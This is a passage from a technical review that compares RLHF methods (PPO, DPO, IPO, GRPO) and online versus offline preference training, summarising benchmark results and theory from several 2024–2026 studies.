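| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

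PPO averaged higher than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. The choice of dataset made several times as much difference. DPO on UltraFeedback beat PPO on each of the other four datasets.

PPO's lead was uneven. On safety it was 2.3 points ahead on average, but all of that came from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so. In coding, the supervised model had scored 45.1, and DPO fell well below that on StackExchange and Nectar while PPO didn't, so PPO's coding advantage came mostly from preserving an existing skill. On truthfulness, DPO was ahead by 2.5 points on average.

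Better reward models helped PPO only slightly. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. The larger model also worked well with a lower β (0.0325 instead of 0.05), which fits the view that the KL penalty can be weaker when the reward is more accurate.

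Unlike DPO, PPO can also train on prompts without labels. When it used prompts from the GSM8K training set and the large reward model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. But weaker reward models did worse on unfamiliar prompts. In a later run with Llama 3, adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall average to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. PPO runs also occasionally collapsed when training continued past one epoch.

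### The same loss with fresh or fixed responses

In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO still differed from DPO in its loss, its reward model and its source of responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss fixed by using IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target margin, for both offline and online training on four datasets. The offline version used fixed pairs, while the online version sampled new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same dataset. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a much larger gold model supplied the original labels and evaluated the results.

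At the same KL divergence from the supervised model, the online version generally had a higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many learning rates and values of β for the offline version but only one setting for the online version, so better tuning doesn't explain the online version's advantage. In both versions, quality rose and then fell as KL increased.

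They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The data were identical apart from their order, but on three of the four datasets there was little improvement. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- **Response quality.** They trained offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the supervised model. The result was only slightly better than the supervised model.
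- **Accuracy at ranking.** Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60–70% of the time and online ones slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses.
- **Model size.** Larger policies narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even at 11 billion parameters.

The shuffling result is the most informative because it suggests that good responses help most when the policy is already close to producing them. A shuffled dataset presents many of them too early or too late. Consistent with this, offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model.

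Tang and colleagues also tracked the likelihood of the preferred responses in the original dataset. It fell in every run, although fresh sampling made the fall smaller online than offline. This is the closest language-model evidence on whether PPO displaces preferred responses, but the online runs used IPO's loss instead of PPO's. The online policies also wrote better responses than those in the dataset, so some of the fall in the online runs was probably appropriate.

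*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) treats on-policy sampling and negative gradients as two ways to make training mode-seeking. A mode-seeking policy concentrates on some of the best responses instead of spreading its probability over all the good ones. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary of the paper, both methods matter most when the best responses are far from what the starting model writes. This may be why Xu and colleagues found large gaps between DPO and PPO in competitive programming and small ones in dialogue.

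### When DPO trains on its own samples

If fresh responses explain most of PPO's lead, DPO should catch up once it has them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO in place of PPO. Offline DPO used response pairs from the original model. Online DPO used new pairs generated at every step, and in a semi-online version, the model generating the responses was updated only once every ten steps. A checker scored the final answers to math problems, and the same reward model scored responses to general instructions for all methods.

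| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on mathematics, and each did better on one of the two general instruction-following tests. Both were far ahead of offline DPO. The offline pairs were on-policy at the start of training, so most of the difference came from keeping the responses up to date. The semi-online results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old responses do little harm. On mathematics, even updating every 100 steps worked, scoring 58.9%.

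Iterative DPO usually changes the reference as well as the data, so part of its benefit could come from a weaker penalty. As calculated earlier, four rounds at β = 0.1 with reference resets and the same rewards have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.025. The general-instruction runs above rule out a weaker penalty as the main explanation, because all the DPO versions there kept the original reference and used the same β.

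On mathematics, the online and semi-online versions did update the reference. Without those updates, responses in an online DPO run became extremely short and the reward fell. But updating the reference can also cause problems. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that when sampling is highly on-policy and updates are aggressive, repeated rounds of IPO can oscillate if preferences are circular, or collapse onto a few responses if preferences follow a clear order. It reports similar behaviour for DPO.

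In the online mathematics runs, the log-probabilities of preferred responses didn't fall substantially, and adding a supervised term didn't help. But those preferred responses were new samples, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed set of good responses kept its probability.

GRPO is also an imperfect substitute for PPO. In *AgentArk* (2026), which trains one model to reproduce the reasoning of several, PPO and GRPO scored within 0.7 points of each other in all eight comparisons. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), where the policy chooses how to set up an AI agent, PPO reached 85.7% on GSM8K, GRPO 81.2% and DPO 79.8%. DPO also needed three times as many trials to collect its pairs. Neither experiment used human preferences, so both are weak evidence about RLHF.

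### Which model is the weak one?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which method performs better depends on what each network can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
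| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF finds the available policy with the highest regularised reward. DPO finds the one that best explains the preferences, which may be a different policy even with online sampling. When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the wrong target, a problem DPO avoids because it doesn't use a separate reward model. If both are weak in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. In this theory, online DPO receives true preferences on its new responses, while RLHF keeps its old reward model.

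Shi and colleagues tested these cases on safety data with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weakened policy and worse with the weakened reward model.

With limited data, DPO has a harder learning problem than reward modeling. Suppose a response has two tokens and gets a reward of 1 only if the second is good. The reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time after first token A, but only 10% of the time after B. A reward model can ignore the first token. But at β = 1, the optimal policy makes A about 2.2 times as likely relative to B as the reference model does, because A more often leads to a reward. DPO has to learn this shift too, and the shift depends on both the reward and the reference model's second-token probabilities.

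Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more data than a reward model when only a few features affect the reward. If $k$ of $d$ features are relevant, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$ with $n$ preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks only as $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, $k\log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$. The proof covers two-token responses, and the reward model has this advantage only with an estimator designed to find the few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models still ranked responses better than DPO models, and the gap was larger with less data.

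They use the theory to reinterpret earlier comparisons. PPO's success on programming fits the case of an accurate reward, since test cases supplied the reward. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper's experiment on film review sentiment to a weak reward model based on GPT-2 Large. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still did better when Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO the true reward in the same experiment. PPO may have been poorly tuned, as the ordinary version was on APPS.
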